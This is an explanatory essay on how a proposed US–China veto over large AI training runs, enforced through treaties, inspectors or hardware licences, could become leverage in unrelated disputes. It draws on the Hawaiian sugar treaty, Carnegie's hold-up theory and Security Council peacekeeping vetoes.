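# How a veto over a rival's AI training could become leverage in other disputes

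## What a rival's veto over AI training would be

A veto over AI training, or *training veto*, is a power by which one state (the *vetoing state*) could stop another (the *training state*) from training a large AI model by withholding its consent. No state holds such a power today. It appears in proposals by researchers who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and who want governments, above all those of the United States and China, to slow or halt its development together. They propose it for safety, because neither government is likely to stop unless it can be sure that the other has stopped too. But a vetoing state could also demand something unrelated to AI in return for its consent, such as a change of policy on Taiwan, a lower tariff or the end of a sanction.

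### Why control starts with chips

Developers train a modern AI model by having computers process enormous quantities of data and adjust, step by step, the numbers inside the model that determine what it does. For a leading model, this takes thousands of specialised chips wired together in data centres. These chips and data centres are usually called *compute*. The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it uses (floating-point operations, or FLOP). A *frontier training run* is large enough to produce a model at or beyond the current best.

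*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives some figures for the scale of AI training. The paper is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research organisation. Sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, cost about $500,000 together in 2025 and would need around a week for a training run of 10²² operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which would keep the same sixteen chips running for nearly six years. Frontier developers therefore buy chips by the thousand, which gives outsiders some chance of noticing a large training run.

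Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for hidden data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and can be monitored. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so a search for a single giant data centre could miss it. Scher and colleagues point out that most of the world's AI chips come from Taiwan, so the supply begins in the territory the United States and China quarrel over most.

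A veto over large training runs, enforced through control of chips, gives a state leverage only as long as its rival can't get the same result from small ones. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train now would take about a ninth of that in two years, and a size limit set just low enough to catch it today would miss it. For this reason, Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research on AI methods.

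### How a state could enforce its refusal

In the simplest arrangement, states agree that any training run above a certain size needs a licence from a treaty body, and each state makes its own companies comply. The vetoing state's power is then its vote in that body. A determined training state could still go ahead without a licence. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the consequences start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could extend to disrupting the project. Going ahead anyway may well be the training state's *outside option*, the best it can do without the other's consent, though it is a poor one.

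Inspectors make defiance harder to hide. The same draft would give states 120 days to move every cluster of more than sixteen H100s, or the equivalent, into declared facilities where foreign inspectors could watch what the chips were doing. An inspector who refuses to sign still cannot switch anything off, but if the state goes ahead anyway, its violation is open rather than hidden.

The third way is to build the need for consent into the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the first of three reports for the British research agency ARIA, describes a design for this, called FlexHEG for short. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller processor, and all data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through that processor. The processor could enforce a rule such as "no run above this size without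 a valid licence". The licence would be a message with a cryptographic signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that the processor can check. If the rule required a Chinese signature, a data centre in Texas full of these chips could not start such a run without one. Breaking open the enclosure would trigger a mechanism that wipes the device's keys and, in some versions, ruins the chip.

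Such a lock would leave the training state with a much worse outside option than a treaty alone would. The state could leave only slowly, by going back to making chips without the extra processor, and Aarne and Petrie (2025) note in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips. Petrie and colleagues expect that enclosures able to resist a hostile government, and their software, could take several years to develop.

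A licence of this kind can stop a chip in one of two ways. The chip can run until the authority sends an order revoking the licence, or the licence can have an end date, on which the chip stops unless a renewal has arrived. The difference matters because the chip's owner controls what information reaches it. An owner who wants to keep training will block an order to stop but has no reason to block a renewal. Petrie and colleagues conclude that a licence that expires is the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch.

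The choice between revocable and expiring licences also matters politically because it sets the *default outcome*, meaning what happens if nobody decides anything. By default, a chip with a revocable licence keeps running, while one with an expiring licence stops. The vetoing state must openly issue an order to revoke a licence, and that order may never arrive, but it can let a licence expire by doing nothing. It doesn't have to accuse anyone or give a reason, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the delay is deliberate. If licences last three months, the state has this opportunity four times a year. The design that works best as a safety device therefore also makes refusal easiest, unless the agreement adds some form of *default approval*, a rule that treats silence or deadlock as consent.

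### Who would decide

Many proposals for limiting AI contain no veto of this kind. Verification schemes let states prove to each other how they have used their chips and leave any punishment to ordinary diplomacy. Other proposals set a compute cap. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Under a pure cap, a developer needs no permission to train below the limit and cannot get permission to exceed it. States bargain when they set the limit and again when one of them wants to change it.

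Scher and colleagues combine a cap with case-by-case approval by the United States and China. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, the state doing the training must report in advance to a technical body, hand over all the training code and give supervised access to the data. On-site inspectors representing the United States and China must then approve the run in writing before it starts. Under the draft article, "Either may withhold approval or require modifications." The inspectors have to check that the code uses only methods from an approved list, but the article doesn't restrict them to refusing on that ground, as a rule of *limited grounds* would, or set a deadline for their answer.

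Those inspectors would mostly be ruling on runs well below the frontier. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, so a frontier run falls under the outright ban. To permit one, the technical body would have to raise the limit or grant an exception, and any member of the draft's Executive Council could veto that decision. The council acts only by consensus, and its only members at first are the United States and China. A rival therefore has the deciding vote on medium-sized runs through its inspector and on frontier runs through its council seat. The council seat surely gives it more bargaining power, since governments and companies would most want permission for frontier runs.

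The technical body can also pause a run already under way if monitoring turns up worrying abilities or behaviour, and the pause lasts until the body judges that the run can safely continue. Because either council member can veto the body's decisions, it seems that either could also keep a paused run paused, when most of the money might already be spent. Scher and colleagues defend the two-power structure by arguing that no agreement can work unless both countries are in it and each can satisfy itself that the other is complying. They grant that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

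The FlexHEG reports leave open who decides. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips whose rules can change only if enough stakeholders from a list fixed in advance authorise the change. Petrie and colleagues allow for anything from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states, and for licences that need the signature of one government, a majority or all of them. They mention that chips could require several states' approval for large new training runs.

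Aarne and Petrie describe a version they think is simple and workable. A small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, must all sign every change to the rules, so any one of them can block it. That power is mild on its own, because the old rules stay in force and a state that can already train under them may be quite content. But the rules also expire, after three months in their example, to keep owners from clinging to an outdated set. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules in time, every chip locks. An approver can therefore stop all computing on those chips by refusing to sign, which is a far wider power than a veto over training.

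Aarne and Petrie warn that a deadlock could let approvers "extract excessive concessions from others", and that the danger would be greatest if one approver had found a way around the lock on its own chips. They propose letting a majority of approvers, or even a single one, extend the current rules. Majority extension would change nothing in an agreement between the United States and China alone, because a majority of two is both of them. With three approvers, two could still act together against the third. If any one approver could extend the rules, none could extract concessions by withholding approval, but a state might secretly prolong old and looser rules for its own data centres.

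Aarne and Petrie also set out the case for the veto. If frontier AI could endanger everyone, perhaps it should go ahead only with the consent of every major power. In that case, they suggest separating the chips for research and development, to which the veto would apply, from the chips that run finished models for hospitals, banks and other users. This would reduce what a state could threaten to block with its veto, but the state could still block frontier training, and they doubt that major states would accept being shut out of that indefinitely.

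### Where matters stood in December 2026

So far, the two governments have agreed to talk. After President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two sides would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). More details followed with President Xi's state visit to Washington in September. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the dialogue is "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and the two countries will also open a channel for communicating about incidents, a term the fact sheet does not define.

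China's list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), matches this closely and includes nothing on licensing or approving anyone's training. AI is the seventh of eight points. The fifth is a 30-billion-dollar reciprocal tariff reduction, and the eighth is a pair of giant pandas for Atlanta. The list shows that the same two leaders settled AI and tariff terms in the same week, but it doesn't indicate that either side traded one for the other. Such a trade would be *issue linkage*, which means making agreement on one matter depend on a concession in another.

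By mid-November the governments were still developing the incident channel and planned to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that, according to US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, the two had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Such an agreement covers how armed forces use AI and doesn't limit what either country can train. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) noted that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open. Export licences for chips are the nearest thing to a training veto that either government has.

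American officials have said plainly that they do not want to go further. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote after the September summit that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", in a post that Stan quotes. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Trump spoke against global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. A training veto is therefore far from current policy, so any evidence of how a government would use one has to come from other approval powers that states have held over each other.

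*Hold-up* means demanding a concession from a party that has already committed itself and would lose heavily from a refusal. For example, it would be hold-up if an American company had installed its chips and paid for its power, and China then refused to sign off on the training run unless the US ended arms sales to Taiwan.

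## Hawaiian sugar and Pearl Harbor

The kingdom of Hawaii faced this kind of demand in the 1880s. By then its planters had built a large sugar industry, relying on a treaty that let their sugar into the United States duty-free. When the two governments agreed to extend the treaty, the US Senate approved the extension only on condition that the United States get exclusive use of Pearl Harbor.

### Seven years of duty-free sugar

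Hawaii had wanted the treaty badly. In February 1873 Henry Pierce, the American minister in Honolulu, reported that officials, planters and merchants there believed free trade with the United States would reverse the decline in the kingdom's population and revenue. *Reciprocity* (Laughlin and Willis, 1903), a history of American trade treaties, reprints his letter. Some of these supporters hoped to win the treaty by ceding the harbour outright, with the land around it. King Lunalilo dropped the idea later that year because so many of his subjects opposed it.

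Hawaii still got its treaty without giving up the harbour. Under the *Treaty of Reciprocity*, signed in January 1875, the United States admitted unrefined sugar, rice and a few other Hawaiian products free of duty, and Hawaii did the same for a long list of American goods. The king also promised not to lease or grant any port to another power while the treaty lasted. The treaty therefore linked trade and harbours from the start, but at this stage Hawaii had agreed only to keep other powers out.

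The treaty took effect on 9 September 1876. It moved fifty or sixty dollars on every ton of sugar from the US Treasury to the planters, according to a commission that the Treasury sent to the islands in 1883. The commissioners counted 38 plantations started between 1875 and 1882, with more than 20,000 acres and about ten million dollars of new capital. American imports of Hawaiian sugar were 17 million pounds in the year to June 1875, 21 million in the fourteen months from then until the treaty began, and 115 million in the year to June 1883. (Laughlin and Willis give 114 million for 1883.) The commission's report survives in *Reciprocity Treaty with Hawaii* (1886), a pamphlet in which Boutwell, a lawyer for the Hawaiian legation, argued for renewing the treaty.

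Nearly all of this investment depended on one customer. In a passage Boutwell reprints, a Senate committee called San Francisco practically the only direct market for the islands' produce. Rice growers were in the same position. Of the 12 million pounds they exported in 1882, all but about 34,000 went to the United States. If Congress brought back the duty, planters could pay it or look for buyers elsewhere, but they could not move the mills and irrigation ditches, and cane already in the ground took about eighteen months to ripen.

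### The price of renewal

The treaty had a fixed term of seven years, to September 1883, after which it would continue until twelve months after either government gave notice. Neither did, so trade went on, but from 1883 a planter could count on only one more year of it. *The Political Instability of Reciprocal Trade* (La Croix and Grandy, 1997) dates the treaty's expiry to 1883, though strictly only the fixed term ended then.

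The treaty was in real danger because American sugar growers and refiners disliked it and had allies in Congress. In January 1883 a House committee took up a bill to end the treaty and recommended amending the treaty instead. A year later the Senate's foreign relations committee advised shelving a resolution to give notice of termination. The two governments tried to settle the matter by signing a seven-year extension on 6 December 1884, and President Arthur sent it to the Senate three days later with a *Special Message*.

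The Senate took more than two years to approve the extension. When it did, on 20 January 1887, it added an article giving the United States the exclusive right to enter Pearl Harbor and to keep a coaling and repair station there. The University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *Regarding the Reciprocity Treaty* confirms that this article came from the Senate. King Kalākaua ratified the amended text on 20 October. The new seven-year term ran from the exchange of ratifications on 9 November 1887, according to the official print of the *Supplementary Convention to limit the duration of the Convention respecting commercial reciprocity*. That document carries its 1884 date of signature, so it is easy to date the harbour clause three years too early.

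Andrade recounts in *The Hawaiian Coinage Controversy* that, between the Senate's vote and the king's ratification, a group of mostly white business and professional leaders rose against Kalākaua and forced a new constitution on him. Castle (1999), in *U.S. Commercial Policy and Hawai'i, 1890–1894*, writes that sugar interests pressed the king to give up the harbour while the treaty lasted. The planters wanted the treaty extended, and the harbour did not belong to them. By one official valuation in 1883, Americans owned $10.2 million of the $15.9 million invested in the plantations, although the Treasury's commissioners thought that fewer than a quarter of the owners were American citizens.

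A training veto could create a similar split. A company would pay for the data centre, but its government would have to make the concession on Taiwan or tariffs. The company would have good reason to lobby for the concession, however much it harmed the country as a whole.

The American demand for the harbour seems more like hold-up than a request for fair compensation. Laughlin and Willis write that what Hawaiians had once thought of offering was "now demanded by this country". When Congress debated the original treaty, opponents estimated that it would cost the Treasury about $457,000 a year in lost duties. By 1883 the figure was about $3.55 million, and a senator could reasonably argue that the harbour made up for a bargain that had become far more expensive than anyone had agreed to. But a naval station did nothing for the Treasury or for the refiners who had complained. The same growth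 in trade had also made Hawaii more dependent on the United States. La Croix and Grandy conclude that the treaty's normal operation steadily weakened Hawaii's bargaining position and let the United States extract better terms.

The concession gave Hawaii little security. In 1890 the McKinley Tariff removed the duty on raw sugar from every country and gave American growers a subsidy. Hawaiian sugar still entered free, as the treaty required, but so did Cuban sugar, and Hawaii fell into a depression. The House then passed a bill declaring that the tariff did not impair the treaty. Laughlin and Willis attribute the bill to the wish to keep Pearl Harbor. La Croix and Grandy call the American conduct opportunistic. Castle disagrees because he finds that Hawaii hardly figured in the tariff debate, which was about Latin American markets and domestic voters.

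The State Department made use of the result, whatever Congress had intended. In 1891 Secretary of State James Blaine offered Hawaii the same subsidy that American growers received, in return for a permanent naval station and the right to land troops to restore order. Queen Liliʻuokalani, who had just come to the throne, refused. Opponents led by American residents and their descendants overthrew her in January 1893, with US marines ashore, and the United States annexed the islands in 1898.

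### Carnegie's model

The political scientist Allison Carnegie has developed a general theory of cases like this. *States Held Hostage* (Carnegie 2014) defines a *political hold-up problem* as one in which a state passes up a productive investment because it would give another state more power to extract political concessions. Under this definition, the damage is often hard to observe, since the investment never happens and nobody makes a demand.

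Carnegie (2015), in *Theoretical Framework*, a chapter of her book *Power Plays*, presents the argument as a game between two states, the Target and the Coercer. The moves come in a fixed order:

1. The Target decides whether to make an irreversible investment that would let it produce a good for export to the Coercer.
2. With some probability, a shock occurs that makes the Coercer keener to influence the Target's behaviour.
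3. If so, the Coercer offers some mix of threats and rewards, using its tariff and its foreign aid, in exchange for a foreign policy concession.
4. The Target accepts or refuses, and the game ends.

Before the Target invests, it can reject a bad offer and lose little. Afterwards, it owns something that earns a good return only if the Coercer keeps its market open. It would then lose more by refusing, which lets the Coercer demand more. A Target that foresees this may decide not to invest, even where both countries would gain from the trade.

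Carnegie's model includes foreign policy because the Coercer needs something to demand, and two governments that agreed on everything abroad would have no concessions to bargain over. In the model, shocks are more likely when the two states want different things, and this raises the risk of hold-up. The risk also rises with the Coercer's power. *Bilateral Agreements and State Similarity* (2015), another chapter of the book, explains that a strong state usually depends less on the trade than its weaker partner does, so only the strong state can threaten to stop it.

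Hawaii and the United States were far more unequal than the United States and China are, so on that count the model suggests less danger from a training veto than the sugar case does. But the United States and China disagree about far more, above all Taiwan. A veto could also create inequality, because a state that has built data centres for a frontier training run needs the other state's signature, while the state that signs may need nothing in return.

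Carnegie cites a proposed natural gas pipeline from Mexico to the United States as an investment that fear prevented. When the two governments discussed it in 1976, Mexico worried that once the pipeline was built, the United States could cut its imports, or even seize the line, unless Mexico met U.S. political demands. The two sides reached no agreement at the time.

The theory predicts too little investment in Hawaiian sugar, yet investors put in a great deal of capital. This may be partly because they would not have to make the concessions themselves. A planter who expected the king to secure the next treaty extension by offering a harbour had little reason to hold back. Seven years of high profits may also have been enough for planters to recover much of what they had spent.

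### How large a concession

A simple rule gives the size of the concession that a state can extract. For a training veto it is

**concession = bargaining share × loss from going without consent**

The loss is the difference between what the training state would have with consent and what it would have under its outside option. This is the most it would give up to get the signature. If the vetoing state loses nothing by consenting, it will accept anything above zero. The two states then bargain over the range between zero and the training state's loss, and the *bargaining share*, a number from 0 to 1, is the part of that range that goes to the vetoing state. A state that loses little by waiting will usually get a larger share. A state that can make a single final offer and stick to it could in principle get the whole range, because the other side does better by accepting any offer that leaves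 it something than by refusing.

The rule assumes that a concession hurts the state making it as much as it helps the state receiving it. In practice, the two can differ. Some concessions would hurt a government so much at home that it would rather bear the full loss, in which case there is no deal.

It also assumes that the vetoing state has no real objection to the training run. If that state thinks the run is dangerous, the concession has to cover the expected harm first, and the bargaining share applies only to what remains of the training state's loss. When the harm is larger than the loss, no concession the training state is willing to make would be enough, and the veto works as its designers intended. Similarly, admitting Hawaiian sugar duty-free cost the Treasury revenue, so part of what the United States got for renewing the treaty was compensation.

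The loss from a refusal is how much less the investment is worth without consent, not how much was spent on it. A chip that can't train a frontier model can still run existing models for paying customers, so refusal would cost its owner less than the purchase price. By the same measure, the remitted duty of $3.55 million is an upper estimate of Hawaii's loss, since planters would have shipped less sugar if they had to pay it. The Treasury secretary estimated in 1883 that the treaty had raised the value of Hawaiian sugar by only $1.57 per hundred pounds, which comes to about $1.8 million a year on 115 million pounds.

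### Why the length of an agreement matters

Suppose a sugar mill costs 70 to build. Over its life it will earn 100 if its sugar enters the American market free, and 20 if it doesn't. With free entry, building the mill yields a gain of 30. But once the mill is built, exclusion would mean a loss of 80. If the importing state has a bargaining share of one half, it can demand a concession worth 40. A builder who would have to bear that concession would be left with 60, less than the mill cost, and so would not build it.

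Suppose the mill lasts 21 years and earns the same amount each year, and a treaty guarantees access for the first seven. By the time the treaty is up for renewal, a third of the income is safe. The loss the importing state can threaten has fallen from 80 to about 53, and the concession from 40 to about 27. The builder keeps about 73 and makes a small profit. With a guarantee of only one year, the concession would be about 38, and nobody would build. With a guarantee of all 21 years, the treaty wouldn't need renewal while the mill was working, and the builder would keep the full 100.

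Short agreements therefore cause underinvestment in anything that outlasts them, which long agreements prevent if they can be enforced. An agreement also has to protect the value of what it grants. Hawaii still had several years of guaranteed access in 1890, when the McKinley Tariff made that access nearly worthless without breaking the treaty's terms. A training approval could lose its value in the same way if the state that gave it then cut off chip supplies.

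### The evidence from the World Trade Organization

Carnegie tests the theory on the World Trade Organization (WTO), which limits its members' tariffs and was designed to rule on disputes between them. In her model, membership prevents the Coercer from changing its tariff to extract a concession. If the theory is right, joining should help most where the fear of hold-up was greatest. *Power Plays* notes that many states join to stop their partners from using trade to coerce them.

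Carnegie therefore compares the effect of WTO membership across pairs of states. She finds that membership raises trade most between politically dissimilar states, such as those that differ in power, regime type and alliances. She then looks for signs that hold-up is the reason. Membership increases trade in contract-intensive goods, whose makers need special inputs or equipment and so depend heavily on their partners keeping their word. It also increases investment in fixed capital, which owners can't easily withdraw.

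Governments don't join the WTO at random, and they often open their economies in other ways at the same time. Comparing pairs of countries deals with part of this problem, because a general reform should raise trade with friends and rivals alike. But trade between rivals may grow more simply because they traded so little before. The findings on contracts and fixed capital are more direct evidence of the mechanism and harder to explain in other ways, though a business-friendly reform could produce them too. Together, the results are good evidence that fear of political demands holds back investment between unfriendly states, but they don't show how often governments make such demands.

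Closing off one means of pressure also leaves the others open. *Agreements and the Displacement of Coercion* (Carnegie 2015) finds that once states join the WTO, their trade flows become less closely tied to political tensions, while other means of influence become more so. An earlier version, *Instruments of Coercion* (2013), identifies two of these other means as foreign aid and preference programmes, under which a government unilaterally grants lower tariffs to chosen countries.

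The substitutes for trade threats are weaker than the threats themselves, and *Reduced Effectiveness of Coercion* (2015) finds that members lose some coercive power overall. Carnegie gives the example of human rights. A government that has given up trade threats has less influence over how its partners treat their own citizens. People who care about those citizens may regret the loss, so a rule against hold-up has a drawback even when it works.

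This suggests that a rule against vetoing AI training for unrelated reasons would reduce the leverage but not remove it. The state with the veto might approve every training request and instead apply pressure through exports of chips or the minerals needed to make them.

The WTO's protection against hold-up has also weakened since Carnegie collected her evidence. Froman (2025), the US trade representative from 2013 to 2017, writes in *After the Trade War* that the organisation has "effectively ceased to function" because it no longer manages to negotiate, monitor or enforce commitments. *States Held Hostage* argues that international institutions solve hold-up because they help to enforce agreements, so an unenforced rule should give an investor little comfort. An AI treaty with only the United States and China as full members would have the same problem, since neither could easily make the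 other obey a ruling.

### The case for linking issues

Many students of diplomacy would object that this makes issue linkage sound like extortion, when it is often how governments reach agreement. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages in International Negotiations*, start from agreements that mostly benefit one side, which leaves the other little reason to sign. A cash payment could fix this, but governments find it hard to justify paying a foreign state for its consent. If a second agreement mostly benefits the side that gains little from the first, the two governments can sign both, and each gives up something on one issue but does better overall.

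In *Negotiation Arithmetic*, Sebenius (1983) treats choosing the issues as part of the negotiation. Adding an issue can create a deal where none existed, but it can also destroy one, for instance by bringing in a quarrel that neither side can settle. He had taken part in the law of the sea talks, where delegations bargained over navigation, fishing and seabed mining together. Tying approval of AI training to Taiwan could well destroy a deal.

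Linkage can also help a government overcome opposition at home. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, studied American trade negotiations with Japan and the European Union from 1970 to 1999. Farmers in both places strongly opposed imports. Both governments were more willing to open their farm markets when the talks formally tied agriculture to industrial goods, because manufacturers who stood to gain from the package had a reason to argue against the farmers.

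The best-known practitioner of linkage is Henry Kissinger, who ran much of American foreign policy under Presidents Nixon and Ford. The Soviet Union wanted arms control talks and more trade, and the United States wanted Soviet help over Vietnam, Berlin and the Middle East. Kissinger held that the United States should not let the Soviet Union benefit from cooperation in one place while making trouble in another. He also thought some linkage was unavoidable, since a great power's conduct in one region affects how others deal with it everywhere. The Soviet Union gave little help over Vietnam, but by 1972 the two governments had agreements on Berlin, nuclear weapons and trade.

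Congress then added its own link through the Jackson–Vanik amendment, which made the lower tariffs promised in the 1972 trade agreement depend on freer emigration, above all for Soviet Jews. Kissinger opposed the amendment. In January 1975 the Soviet government rejected the trade agreement rather than accept the condition. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975.

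### Telling a package deal from a hold-up

In both cases, American legislators added a political condition to a trade agreement that the two governments had already signed. Hawaii gave in and the Soviet Union refused. Power explains some of this, but Hawaii had also committed itself much further. It had 38 new plantations that relied on low American tariffs. The Soviet Union had not built an industry around such tariffs, so refusing left it roughly where it had been.

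In practice, a demand is a hold-up if the party facing it has already committed itself in reliance on the other's consent. Otherwise the demand is part of a package deal, however unpleasant, and the party can compare the whole bargain with having no bargain. By this test, the treaty of 1875 was a package deal, including the king's promise to keep other powers out of his ports, while the harbour clause of 1887 was a hold-up.

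The planters relied on the treaty knowing that it guaranteed them only seven years, and the United States broke no promise by asking for more afterwards. Hold-up in the economists' sense doesn't require a broken promise, but a party that invests knowing the risk has a weaker complaint than one that was given assurances. It could even invest in order to make refusal look unreasonable. For example, a government might let its companies finish an enormous data centre before applying for a licence, then blame its rival for the waste if the rival refuses.

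For a training veto, the test depends mostly on when the request is made. If China asked for a change in American policy on Taiwan as a condition of joining an AI treaty, the United States could weigh the request against having no treaty. Kissinger would have recognised that kind of bargain. If China made the same request after the data centres were built, it would be a hold-up.

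## Security Council votes on peacekeeping, 1996 to 2002

Five states can veto resolutions in the United Nations Security Council, and two of them have used that power over peacekeeping missions to press demands on other issues. The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the other ten serve two-year terms. A resolution passes if at least nine members vote for it and no permanent member votes against it. A permanent member that dislikes a resolution but doesn't want to block it can abstain.

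The Council usually sends peacekeepers under a mandate that lasts for a fixed period, often six months or a year. To extend the mandate, it must pass another resolution, which any permanent member can veto. If the Council does nothing, the mandate expires and the mission has to leave. If a mission had no end date, the Council could end it only by passing a resolution, so a single friendly permanent member could keep it in place with a veto. Sanctions relief under the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme resembled a fixed-term mandate, because it would end unless the Council voted to continue it.

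A permanent member that wants something from a country hosting peacekeepers therefore knows in advance when that country will next need its vote. China used such a vote against Haiti in 1996 and Macedonia in 1999, and the United States did so over Bosnia in 2002. In 1997, China blocked a mission to Guatemala before it started.

### Haiti, 1996

At the end of February 1996, the United Nations had about 4,100 soldiers in Haiti under a mandate that expired on the 29th. Haiti's new president had asked for a gradual withdrawal. The Secretary-General proposed keeping 1,900 soldiers and 300 police there for six more months, at a cost of about $56 million. The Council approved 1,200 soldiers and 300 police for four months, according to the United Nations (1996) summary of the meeting.

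The lower number, 1,200, was the most China would accept, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Mission in Haiti Is Extended for Four Months*, which also reported that the Council averted a Chinese veto only hours before the mandate expired. Diplomats attributed China's position to anger at Haiti and the United States over their dealings with Taiwan. China regards Taiwan as part of its territory and objects when other governments treat it as a state, as Haiti did. *The China Veto and the Guatemalan Peace Process* (Haq, 1997) reports that when President Jean-Bertrand Aristide mentioned Taiwan in a 1994 speech to the UN, Haitian diplomats hurried to have the mention removed from the transcript.

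Qin Huasun, China's ambassador, gave the Council other reasons. He argued that Haiti's main task was now reconstruction, that the UN was short of money, and that the mission should leave on schedule. The point about money was fair, since the Secretary-General had also cited the UN's financial crisis as a reason to shrink the mission, and Russia too had reservations about continuing it at UN expense. The British representative, however, said his government had found some of the objections difficult to understand.

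Canada made up the shortfall by sending 600 to 700 soldiers at its own expense, which brought the force back to about the size the Secretary-General wanted. China got most of what it asked for if its concern was the UN's budget, but Canada's contribution largely prevented it from punishing Haiti, if that was its aim. Haiti made no known concession over Taiwan. The Canadian representative said his government had acted because the alternative was no force at all. He called the arrangement "certainly not an ideal" one and said it was no model for future missions.

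### Guatemala, 1997

Guatemala's government and the rebels of the Guatemalan National Revolutionary Unity signed a final peace agreement on 29 December 1996, after 36 years of civil war. They had already agreed that their formal ceasefire would begin only once a UN team was fully in place to verify it. The Secretary-General asked the Council for 155 military observers for three months, at a cost of $3.4 million. The observers would watch army units pull back while about 3,000 rebels gathered at eight assembly points and handed in their weapons. The two sides had therefore committed to a plan that needed the Council's consent before the Council had given it.

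China vetoed the observers on 10 January 1997, with the other fourteen members in favour. According to the United Nations (1997) summary of the debate, Qin this time openly gave Taiwan as the reason. He complained that Guatemala had for four years supported efforts at the UN to split China, and had invited Taiwanese representatives to the signing ceremony despite Chinese warnings. Before the vote, Guatemala's representative had told the Council that the two governments were already discussing their differences and that bilateral matters had no place there. Costa Rica's representative regretted that the veto was cast for reasons that had little to do with Central America.

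Ten days later China voted for the same 155 observers, and the Council approved them unanimously. On the same day Qin sent the Council a position paper, circulated as *Letter dated 20 January 1997 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Qin 1997). The paper explicitly links China's support to Guatemala's conduct, which it describes as an obstacle, and states that "only when these obstacles are removed can China positively consider this question". According to the paper, China had made "reasonable suggestions" and the two governments had reached agreement. The new resolution took note of the letter (United Nations 1997).

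Neither government published the terms. Haq's anonymous sources told him that Guatemala had agreed to stop raising Taiwan's status in the General Assembly. It did not have to apologise for the invitation or break off relations with Taiwan. *Taiwan's “Macedonian Project,” 1999–2001* (Tubilewicz, 2004) also reports that Guatemala promised to stop backing Taiwan's yearly attempts to join the UN. Guatemala gave up little by this, because China and its supporters had easily kept the matter from ever coming to a vote. In return, the ceasefire could begin.

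The veto brought China some bad publicity. Haq quotes a *Washington Post* editorial that called it "particularly cynical" and noted that China was at the same time asking the United States not to link trade with human rights. A UN source told Haq that some countries were talking of raising Taiwan's representation at the next General Assembly, which was just what China wanted to prevent. Guatemala was careful not to complain. After the second vote, its representative thanked the whole Council, and especially one unnamed member for its "understanding", according to the verbatim record of the United Nations' *3732nd Meeting* (1997).

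### Macedonia, 1999

The Security Council first sent UN troops to Macedonia in 1992 to prevent the fighting elsewhere in the former Yugoslavia from spreading there. By early 1999, about 1,050 soldiers were watching the borders with Albania and Yugoslavia. China had long supported the mission. In July 1998, the Council unanimously renewed it until 28 February 1999 (United Nations, 1998).

On 27 January 1999, a month before that date, Macedonia's new government established diplomatic relations with Taiwan, hoping for large sums in return. *China Vetoes* (Winfield, 1999) puts Taiwan's promises at $235 million in aid and a possible $1 billion in investment. Four days later the Chinese ambassador warned that unless Macedonia reversed its decision at once, China would break off relations and reconsider its support for the UN mission. Macedonia confirmed the decision on 8 February, and China suspended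 relations the next day.

Tubilewicz writes that Macedonian ministers took the warning calmly. The foreign minister thought a permanent member of the Council had a duty to keep the peace whatever its bilateral problems. The information minister said the government was counting on American pressure or China's conscience. Critics at home and abroad asked why the government hadn't waited a few weeks until the Council had renewed the mission.

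China vetoed the renewal on 25 February. Thirteen members voted in favour. Russia abstained because it wanted the mission to concentrate on monitoring an arms embargo. The mandate expired three days later and the soldiers went home. According to the United Nations (1999) account of the meeting, Qin justified the veto entirely on the merits of the mission, saying that Macedonia was stable, the mission had met its original goals, and the UN should spend its limited money in Africa and other places that needed it more. He denied that the quarrel over Taiwan had played any part and called such accusations "totally groundless", according to Inter Press Service's *China Veto Dooms UN Mission in Macedonia* (1999).

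Most diplomats did not believe him, with good reason. China had voted for the same mission seven months earlier, and the fighting in neighbouring Kosovo had grown more dangerous since then. The Secretary-General agreed that Macedonia had so far escaped harm but wanted the troops to stay because of that danger. China's ambassador in Macedonia had also made the link in January. Macedonia's representative told the Council that the veto rested on "bilateral considerations". The Council's Canadian president agreed that a bilateral dispute was behind the veto but also blamed Macedonia for provoking China.

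China may have learned from the criticism in 1997 that it was better not to mention Taiwan. A state that vetoed a rival's AI training could likewise leave out the real dispute and claim that the run was unsafe. Outsiders would find that claim much harder to judge than a claim that Macedonia was at peace, because they might not be able to inspect the model or the training plan, and even experts who could might disagree.

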